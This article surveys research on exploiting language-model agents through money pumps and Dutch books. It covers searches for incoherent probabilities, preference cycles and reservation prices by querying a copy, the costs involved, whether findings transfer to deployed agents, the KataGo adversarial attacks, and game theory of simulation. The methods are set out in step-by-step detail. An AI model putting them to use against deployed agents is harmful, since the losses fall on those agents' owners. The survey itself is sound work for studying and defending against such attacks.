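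An exploiter could profit from a bad update if the agent had committed to the right odds beforehand. The exploiter would sell the agent a ticket on the first protein for 96.7 cents, refundable if the measurement came out differently, and buy it back for 64.3 cents afterwards. A copy makes this much easier to plan, because the exploiter can show it an imaginary measurement and see how the copy's opinion changes.

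### Must next-word predictors be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that better training cannot fix the problem, because predicting the most likely next probability statement is different from working out a probability. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| | Model's confidence | A | B | A or B |
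|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but a model that always gives the most likely answer will assign 30% to A, 40% to B and 30% to "A or B", because two of the hypotheses agree on the last figure. With tickets that pay $100, it will buy the first two for $70, sell the third for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could answer with the weighted averages, which add up. Most deployed models draw an answer at random, which Goldstein considers worse because the model may then give conflicting answers to the same question.

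He makes the same argument about preferences. Suppose the purchasing agent ranks three contracts from best to worst, giving a weight of 0.4 to the ranking CBA and 0.2 each to BAC, ACB and ABC. The rankings that put B above A then have a total weight of 0.6, as do those that put C above B and those that put A above C. If the agent always gives the most likely answer, it will pay for every swap in the cycle.

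The argument assumes that the model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they reflect one consistent view of how the events are related. It also assumes that the model is uncertain enough to give every hypothesis less than half its confidence. Goldstein thinks training encourages both, because text about probabilities varies as much as any other text and training penalizes overconfident predictions.

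Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that the incoherence they measured mostly has another cause. If a semantically coherent model nearly always answers 30% for A and 40% for B, and A and B are mutually exclusive, it must nearly always answer 70% for "A or B". GPT-OSS-120B gave nearly the same answers every time, but they did not add up. The incoherence in those stable answers probably comes from a lack of semantic coherence, which Goldstein assumes, rather than from choosing among several coherent hypotheses.

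"Never" is also harder to defend when a model reasons before answering. A model can write out the three hypotheses, calculate that the average for A is 21%, and then predict "21%" as the next words with near certainty. Goldstein's point about varied text applies much better to guessing what a stranger would say than to finishing a calculation, as Gemma did when it gave an exact answer to the protein problem. Goldstein accepts that a model could in principle be coherent within a single conversation.

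His argument is more convincing as a warning about separate sessions, where a calculation in one session doesn't constrain the answers in another. Even then, it doesn't show how large the flaw is. All 15 of Andrews and Sarkar's models predict tokens, but their arbitrage profits differ by a factor of about 100. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against them. How much they could take would depend on the size of the flaw.

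### Whether agents bet on what they state

Nobody made a trade in any of these tests. A stated probability is a betting quotient only if the agent would buy and sell at that price, and an exploiter that wrongly assumes so can lose money. Suppose the exploiter charges the purchasing agent 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the shipment arrives, expecting to sell it the opposite ticket too, but the agent refuses the second one. The exploiter is left with an ordinary gamble and loses 40 cents if the shipment arrives.

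*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models in a betting market, even models that were accurate or well calibrated, often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. It also reports that some models' updated beliefs differed from the correct update by as much as 30% on average.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, adding the diagnosis should not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. In a statistical test, the diagnosis added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. It reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, compared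 with 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have coherent probabilities. An agent that states incoherent probabilities and bets according to them would suit an exploiter best, since the exploiter needs both.

Language models' stated probabilities seem to be increasingly consistent with their bets. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined did.

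Some of the questions were bets. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the chance of winning is above a third, and GPT-5.6 Terra switched from declining to accepting fairly close to that threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be a form of risk aversion.

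Weaker models tend to give an exploiter the largest measured profits, but they are also less likely to trade at the prices they state. This partly offsets their appeal as targets.

### The price of a probing run and the width of a spread

Questioning a copy costs about 22 cents at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, or 1.6 cents for each of the 14 questions, if a question takes 1,500 tokens of input, mostly the 60 past returns, and 500 tokens of reasoning and answer. To recover that cost, a bettor would need to stake $1.12 against a target as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2, or about $108 against one as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B.

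A copy also lets the exploiter find the most profitable bets before placing any. Probing all 100 stock-days would cost $22.40. Against a target like GPT-OSS-120B, the exploiter would need about $10,800 in stakes to recover that if it bet equally on all 100, but at most $2,240 if it bet only on the six with a profit of at least 0.01. Making the offers can cost more than the search. At 20 cents per live attempt, as in the earlier example, the three tickets in the share-return book cost 60 cents to place, and it takes $54 in stakes to earn that back.

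The simplest defense is a gap between the agent's buying and selling prices. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) defines the buying price as the most an agent will pay for a bet and the selling price as the least it will accept to sell it. An agent with this gap, called a *bid-ask spread*, no longer has a single betting quotient.

Suppose the agent buys at s below its stated probability and sells at s above it, a spread of 2s. Every unit staked then costs the bettor an extra s, whichever side it takes. The sure profit disappears once s is as large as the arbitrage profit, so the spread has to be twice that profit.

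| Target | Arbitrage profit | Spread needed on a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, average | 0.0021 | 0.4 cents |
| Share-return example | 0.0111 | 2.2 cents |
| Shipment, quotients of 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 cents |
| Mistral Small 3.2, average | 0.199 | 40 cents |

An owner who relied on the averages would set the spread too low, because an exploiter with a copy looks for the exceptions. With GPT-OSS-120B, an exploiter could still make a sure profit on up to 15 of the 100 stock-days if the spread were 1 cent, and on up to six if it were 2 cents. A 40-cent spread would protect the agent mainly by keeping it from trading. An agent that values a ticket at 50 cents would pay no more than 30 cents for it and sell it for no less than 70, so it would turn down most fair offers.

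## Finding preference cycles and price limits by questioning a copy

An exploiter can look for cyclic preferences much as it looks for incoherent probabilities. It asks a copy to choose between two options at a time, each pair in a fresh session, and checks whether the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It can also ask the copy about prices to learn how much the agent would pay for each swap in the cycle.

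### Searching for a cycle

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to ask about, so there are 3 for the three supply contracts and 1,225 for 50 options. Suppose the copy always gives the same answer to the same question and never declares a tie. If its choices contain a cycle of any length, they also contain a cycle of three, so the exploiter only needs to look for cycles of three.

Suppose an agent would swap A for B, B for C, C for D and D for A, and we ask it about A and C. If it prefers A, it will swap C for A, so A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers C, it will swap A for C, so A, C and D form a cycle. Asking about two options that are not neighbors shortens a larger cycle in the same way. If the two options are on opposite sides, the question roughly halves the cycle, and six questions are enough to reduce a cycle of 50 options to three.

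The exploiter rarely has to ask about all 1,225 pairs. It can first arrange the 50 options in a chain, in which the copy prefers each option to the next one down. To place each new option, the exploiter compares it with the middle of the chain, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. This takes at most 237 questions, and it works even if the preferences are cyclic, because only neighbors have to be in the right order. The exploiter then tests pairs that are further apart. If the copy prefers an option to one higher in the chain, those two and everything between them form a cycle. If 2% of these pairs are reversed, it takes about 50 tests to find one, for a total of about 287 questions. Ruling out cycles would still take all 1,225, because any untested pair might complete one.

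### Finding the highest price

Suppose the agent holds contract A, and its reservation price for swapping to B, the most it will pay, is between $0 and $1,000. The exploiter asks the copy whether it would pay $500, then $750 if it says yes or $250 if it says no. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to less than a dollar and cost 40 cents in queries. The method assumes that an agent willing to pay one price would also pay any lower one.

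Knowing the reservation price can matter more than saving on queries. In the earlier cost example, the exploiter charged $1 per swap and broke even at the 26th cycle. If the agent would have paid $4 per swap, the exploiter could have learned this by spending $1.20 on 30 more questions, and would have broken even at the sixth cycle.

Knowing an agent's price limit is useful even when the agent has no preference cycle. A supplier that would sell a contract for $500 can ask for $640 if it knows the buyer's agent will go that high. The agent's preferences may still be coherent, so this is hard bargaining rather than exploitation in the strict sense.

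### How many times to ask

Real models often answer at random to some extent. Suppose the copy picks C over B 60% of the time, and the exploiter wants to be sure that this is not a coin flip. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the share in m independent answers is likely to stray from the true probability:

**P(error of ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2mε²)**

An error of 10 percentage points would make a 60% choice look like a coin flip, so ε is 0.1. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives

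**m = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) = 3.69 / 0.02 ≈ 184**

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 96 answers per pair. With 184 answers for each of 1,225 pairs, the exploiter would need to ask 225,400 questions. Up to 5% of the pairs, or about 61, could still be wrong. Being 95% confident about all the pairs at once would take 540 answers per pair.

Clear preferences take far fewer answers to detect, because m is inversely proportional to the square of ε. For a 90% choice, ε is 0.4 and 12 answers are enough. An exploiter has little reason to pursue 60% choices, since an agent that is nearly indifferent probably won't pay much to swap. It can build the chain with 12 answers per comparison and drop the pairs that remain unclear. Some of the 293 comparisons may be wrong, so once the exploiter finds a cycle, it should check each of the three steps another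 184 times.

| Search among 50 options | Questions | Cost at 4 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, once | 1,225 | $49 |
| Every pair, 184 times | 225,400 | $9,016 |
| Every pair, 540 times | 661,500 | $26,460 |
| Chain and tests, once | 293 | $12 |
| Chain and tests, 12 times, then checking the cycle | 4,068 | $163 |

### Stable cycles and chance cycles

Asking each question only once is risky because noise in the answers can also produce cycles. Suppose an agent has a single ranking and answers in line with it 90% of the time. If the exploiter asks once about each pair among three options, the answers will form a cycle 9% of the time. Fifty options contain 19,600 groups of three, so the exploiter would see about 1,760 false cycles. If it acted on one, the agent would usually refuse at least one of the swaps.

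Psychologists and economists use two conditions to separate noise from real inconsistency. Write P(A,B) for the probability that the agent chooses A over B, and suppose that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(A,C) to be at least 1/2 as well. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. If P(A,B) is 70% and P(B,C) is 80%, for example:

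| P(A,C) | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | Holds | Holds |
| 65% | Holds | Fails |
| 40% | Fails | Fails |

An agent satisfies the strong condition if it gives each option a fixed score, adds independent random errors of the same kind, and picks the higher total. Such noise alone therefore cannot explain a failure of the condition. But at 65% the agent still usually chooses A over C, so the exploiter has no cycle to use. Its usual choices form a cycle only in the 40% case.

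### Inconsistencies that noise does not explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise around a single ranking could explain. This held when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

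Some of the failures were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the test measures failures of the strong condition, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that an AI model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. This resembles the voting paradox, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A although every voter has a consistent ranking. If an AI model used the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each, it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Goldstein's argument about predicting the likeliest ranking relies on a similar conflict. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the AI models' choices better than one with a single ranking. But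 in 8 of the 28 combinations of AI model and task, the fitted statistical model used only one ranking, and people's choices about the runaway car also required more than one.

The cause of a cycle matters to an exploiter because an agent that switches between consistent rankings is a less reliable target. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three swaps, so the probabilities of the three swaps can add up to at most 2, an average of two-thirds. The purchasing agent makes all three swaps every time, so its probabilities add up to 3, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Its cycle comes from comparing contracts on two criteria out of three. If a mixed agent kept to one ranking throughout a session, the exploiter would also have to spread the swaps over several sessions.

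### Prices that do not add up

An agent whose ranking has no cycles can still be open to a money pump if its prices conflict. Suppose it prefers C to B and B to A. It values moving from A to B at $5 and from B to C at $4, but moving directly from A to C at only $6. The exploiter charges $5 and then $4 for the two swaps, then pays the agent $6 to go back from C to A. The agent has A again and is $3 poorer. This works only if the agent will trade at its stated amounts in both directions, as with a betting quotient.

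Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for conflicts of this kind in judgments about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They gave six models a description of a customer's preferences, then asked either for the most the customer would pay for one item or for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. They asked every question in a separate session, and each model answered 300 questions 15 times.

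If a model's answers reflected one dollar value per item, the price differences around any closed loop would add up to zero. Ford and colleagues tested six models on nine sets of questions. Five models failed this test on every set, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. Even the best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

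Those percentages combine both types of question, so they are not profits. The closest match to the $3 example is a comparison between one direct step and two smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.8 gave conflicting answers in 66 of 96 such comparisons and Qwen did so in 6, but the gaps were generally smaller than those between the two types of question. The models were also asked to estimate what a customer would pay, not to trade.

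In between 2% and 12.5% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, the separate prices clearly favored one offer and the direct comparison clearly favored the other. The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a much higher rate of such reversals for gambles chosen to bring out a pattern that psychologists found in people in the 1970s. Four models chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, and gave a selling price for each gamble in separate sessions.

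Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Some disagreement is inevitable when both answers are random, so the author also calculated the least that any pairing of the answers could produce. For example, if a model chose the safer gamble 80% of the time but priced it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of the pairs must disagree. This minimum was 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so noise is unlikely to be the main explanation.

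An exploiter could use the reversal directly. If an agent prices the riskier gamble at $5 and the safer one at $4 but prefers the safer one in a choice, the exploiter sells it the riskier gamble for $5, swaps that for the safer one, and buys the safer one back for $4. The agent ends up with neither gamble and $1 poorer. The post tested only selling prices, though, and an agent may refuse to buy at the price for which it would sell. Putting the planned offer to the copy as a yes-or-no question is therefore a more reliable way to find a reservation price than asking for a number.

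### Models that choose consistently

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) found much less inconsistency in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. In 60,000 memoryless trials, the models chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, with each set presented in six formats. For every combination of model, set and format, the researchers tested weak stochastic transitivity and the hypothesis that the model drew on a mixture of consistent rankings.

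Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and only one of the 11 concerned the weak condition. An exploiter looking for a cycle in the models' usual choices would therefore have found good evidence of one in only 1 of 300 cases. All 11 failures came from versions tuned for chat or instructions, which companies are likely to deploy. Six of the failures occurred when the question gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

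This result is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' finding, because the strong condition is much easier to violate than the weak one, and gambles with a clear expected value are easier to rank than jokes. Researchers who study human choice have had a similar dispute. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered more than 20 studies that reported cyclic preferences in people or animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

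Reasoning before answering also seems to help. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. Prompts that induced an emotion such as fear made them slightly less consistent. The results in the gambling post also suggest that reasoning helps, but the 30.7% reported there shows that a lot of inconsistency can remain at the highest settings.

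Larger models may be more consistent too. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which large models mostly satisfied the expected-utility axioms, but calls the trend contested because Ajayi and colleagues later found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models made coherent choices about the economic content of investment portfolios but weighted identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed. If the purchasing agent favored whichever contract came first in the message, an exploiter could run a cycle with only two contracts, listing B first to sell the swap from A to B, then listing A first to sell the swap back.

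### From a cycle to a money pump

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper constructed both kinds of scheme against language models in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), and showed that incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences made the models directly exploitable. They also reduced the violations by correcting the models' outputs afterwards. Andrews mentions no amounts of money, so his account is evidence that such pumps exist but not that they would be profitable.

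A pump is profitable only if the agent prefers each new option strongly enough to make the swaps worthwhile. Chawla and colleagues forced their models to choose, so even an indifferent model had to name an option. The exploiter should therefore ask the copy about the actual swap, including the price. The agent doesn't have to pay at every step. In the version Gustafsson uses to introduce his book, the first two swaps are free and the agent pays a small sum only for the last. The total payment still has to exceed the 60 cents that three live attempts cost.

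The exploiter must also be able to deliver the goods and take them back. Nobody can sell an agent a longer half-life, and many real goods are also hard to deliver or take back. To pump the purchasing agent, an exploiter would need access to all three supply contracts and a way to cancel each one after a single swap. A $1 fee for each cancellation would use up the whole $3.

Finally, the agent needs authority to trade. If the purchasing agent only recommends swaps and a manager signs them, the manager may notice that the company is about to pay for the contract it had last week. A spending limit might also stop the agent before the 26th cycle. Questioning the bare model would not reveal either safeguard.

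## When results from a copy carry over to the deployed agent

An exploiter queries a copy but earns money only from the deployed agent, which may differ from the copy in ways the exploiter cannot see, such as its spending limit. A finding *transfers* if the deployed agent would accept the offers that the copy accepted.

### What has to match

An agent's probability of accepting an offer depends on its weights, its sampling settings and everything in its context, including the owner's instructions, tools and private notes on past deals. If the exploiter's copy matches all of these, including the model version, it accepts as often as the deployed agent does, though random sampling can still make their answers differ on a particular occasion. An imperfect copy may be good enough, because the exploiter only needs the purchasing agent to accept three particular swaps.

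Some differences matter far more than others. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three AI models shop on a mock web page showing eight products in two rows of four. The study varied several of these components separately, though the sizes of the effects are dated because the models are from 2025.

The effect of a rewritten product title depended heavily on the buying model's weights. An AI seller rewrote a mousepad's title after seeing what GPT-4.1 had bought, and the mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. With the same title, its share rose by 5.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini increase could be due to chance.

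An exploiter that guesses the owner's instructions wrongly may find that only some of its results carry over to the deployed agent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept favoring the same places on the page even when Allouah and colleagues told them to ignore a product's position. But an added instruction to put price first did change how GPT-4.1 responded to price. A 10% price cut raised the odds that it would choose a product by about 18% with the standard instructions and by 165% with the added one.

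The format of the product information can matter too. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred products in the middle columns of the web page, but preferred the first product when it received them as a text list. Private context is harder to guess, and the exploiter can't assume that irrelevant notes in it have no effect, since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks could raise incoherence tenfold.

Sampling settings matter most when the agent is undecided. In the earlier example, the agent would accept each swap 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% of the time at 1. An exploiter that offered each swap once would therefore complete the cycle 68% of the time at the lower temperature and 39% at the higher one.

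Finally, the copy must not recognize that it is being tested. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that a good enough simulation ensures this, so an exploiter's test offers need to look real, with plausible documents and supplier names.

### What each kind of access reveals

With open weights, an exploiter can see the model's token probabilities. If the agent answers without reasoning first, the exploiter can read the chance of "accept" instead of estimating it from 184 answers. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. But it can't see the owner's private context or check that the owner runs the same weights. The owner may have trained the model further, or a hosting company may have compressed it to save money. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined seven such hosts and found that one of their main weaknesses was incomplete disclosure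 of compression and similar changes.

An exploiter who queries a public interface is probably getting answers from the same model that the deployed agent uses. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated version names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one fixed snapshot. Only two published which snapshot each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's safety documents. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved the model behind it through several versions. If an agent's owner has pinned an old snapshot and the exploiter uses the general name, they may therefore be using different models.

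*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change a provider can make to a service without changing its name. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. In either case, the customer cannot tell from the response that anything has changed.

An exploiter with access only to a similar model can learn about habits that many models share. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every kind of buying agent strongly favored the first proposal it received, and often chose the second or third less than 7% of the time. Preferences among search results varied more. Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical businesses in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches. An exploiter that had tested only a different model would have correctly sent its proposal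 early, but could easily have chosen the wrong position in the search results.

An exploiter can also ask a language model to play the target. The negotiating agent in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) gives a stand-in model the negotiation so far and asks it to respond as the opponent would. The stand-in is instructed to assume the best outcome for the negotiator when it is unsure. An exploiter that used the same instructions would overestimate its chances, and each mistake would lead to a failed live attempt. The stand-in also needs a history of real offers to learn from, so it saves fewer live attempts than a copy would.

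### One finding, many owners

Agents with the same weights may all have the same flaw, whereas people have different inconsistencies, so an exploiter that has studied one person has to start again with the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. It adds that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities. In the experiments of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models' choices were much more alike than people's when neither group had a reason to agree or disagree.

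The effect on profit depends on how often the finding transfers. Suppose the exploiter approaches M owners, once each, and the finding transfers to a share τ of them. Where it transfers, the exploiter makes three live attempts and gains $3. Where it doesn't, the agent refuses the first swap and the exploiter loses the 20 cents that the offer cost. With $12 of queries and $50 of fixed costs, as before, the profit formula becomes

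**profit = 3τM − [12 + 0.20 × (1 + 2τ)M + 50] = (2.60τ − 0.20)M − 62**

| Share of owners to whom the finding transfers | Owners needed to break even | Profit from 100 owners |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 | $178 |
| 50% | 57 | $48 |
| 25% | 138 | −$17 |
| 10% | 1,034 | −$56 |

Below about 8%, the exploiter loses money on the average owner and can never recover its costs, even if refused offers bring no extra penalties.

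Updates limit how many owners the exploiter can reach before the model changes. If the exploiter approaches two owners a day and the finding transfers to half of their agents, it breaks even on day 29. If the provider replaces the model after day 30, the exploiter will have made a profit of $4, or lost $35 if the transfer rate was 25%. An update can also remove the flaw from every agent at once, which never happens with a population of people.

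How long a finding lasts varies widely. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect of GPT-4o's evaluations that appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight in June, under the same dated model name. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update. Allouah and colleagues repeated their shopping experiments after nearly two months and found no significant change in GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. But when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the same project, the model's slight preference for the bottom row of the page became a clear preference for the top row.

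An exploiter with a public interface can watch for such changes by asking the copy about the three swaps once a day, which costs 12 cents, less than a single refused offer. If the copy's answers vary by chance, the exploiter has to repeat the questions to detect an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 2023 models by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Asking about each swap 12 times would cost $1.44. Even then, the exploiter learns only whether the copy has changed, not whether the owner has changed the agent's instructions or moved to another model.

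### Practicing on a frozen copy of a Go program

The best-documented attack by offline practice was on KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had an attacking program play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. When it looked ahead, it used the copy to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. It practiced first against early, weak versions and then against stronger ones.

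The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo moved without looking ahead, and took only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. But its success depended on KataGo's settings. KataGo normally examines many positions before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At eight visits, an attacker that predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search won only 15% of games, while one that simulated the search in full won 88%.

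Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo against premature passing, and the attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained the attacker further against that version, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

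The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it didn't beat KataGo by knowing more about Go. In that respect it resembles an exploiter, although losing a game differs from accepting a losing set of trades. The search also took a lot of computation, as practicing the second attack required 14% as much as training KataGo.

The attack transferred unevenly to other systems. It also worked on a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. Against two other superhuman programs it had never practiced against, it won 6.1% of games (Leela Zero) and 3.5% (ELF OpenGo). Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. The compute-heavy search only had to happen once, and afterwards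 anyone who understood the trick could try it on other systems.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by including positions from the attack in its training. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but after more practice it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two newer versions of KataGo with more of this training, and two other defenses. One defense alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives win rates for ring attacks that had practiced against each program. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI.

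| Program attacked | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

After nine rounds of defense, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already met, and each round took much less computation than the attack before it. But an attacker with a frozen copy can always practice after the defender has finished. One new attacker used less than 5% of the nine-round program's computation and beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, though in only 4% at 4,096.

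These results are old, and there seems to be no published test of whether newer Go programs are still vulnerable. The programs tested also learned by playing against themselves, so the win rates don't indicate how often an attack on a language-model agent would succeed.

### When simulation is worth its cost

So far the target has been passive, but an owner who knows that others can simulate its agent may choose a different agent, which changes when simulation is worthwhile. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyzes such situations, starting with a problem of trust.

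Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If Bobble cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. If Bobble defects, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant, and hire the assistant only if it would cooperate. The table shows what Alice and Bobble gain, in thousands of dollars.

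| Alice, Bobble | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bobble, it would defect against anyone who trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. If she can, there is also an equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own) where they usually do business. In it, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and Bobble defects with probability 7/100. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 if Alice doesn't simulate and nothing if she does, which averages $25,000, the same as it gets by cooperating. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so her average saving equals the cost. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

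If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability depends on Bobble's payoffs, which haven't changed. Bobble now defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. Cheaper simulation therefore makes Bobble defect less often without making Alice simulate more often. If the price rose above $20,000, simulating would cost Alice more than the deal is worth, and she would walk out again.

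Kovařík and colleagues prove that when simulating a player takes few enough resources, it can make both sides better off in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. In these games, both sides would gain if the simulated player could commit in advance. A company might therefore let suppliers simulate its purchasing agent to show that it pays its bills.

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can benefit only the simulator. Suppose a target picks a number from 1 to 10 and an opponent guesses it, with the loser paying the winner $1. Without simulation, the guesser loses an average of 80 cents a round. If it can pay 50 cents to simulate the target's choice, it makes 50 cents a round and the target loses $1. A money pump is similar because every dollar the exploiter collects comes from the agent's owner.

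This example assumes that the simulation reveals even the target's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another example from the 2023 paper, two people could start a profitable business together, but one of them has to protect the profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, the first would refuse to go into business. An owner whose agent has a secret price limit might likewise refuse to deal with a supplier that can simulate the agent.

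Even free simulation can leave the simulator worse off. Suppose a supplier can offer a high or a low price, and a buyer's agent can be flexible or insist on a low price. The payoffs below follow one of the paper's examples, but the supplier and buyer are added for illustration.

| Supplier, buyer | Agent is flexible | Agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| High price | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

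The buyer does better with a flexible agent whatever the supplier charges, so without simulation the supplier expects flexibility, charges the high price and gets a payoff of 2. If the buyer expects the supplier to simulate the agent, it can deploy one that insists on the low price. The supplier learns this from the simulation, offers the low price and gets only 1.

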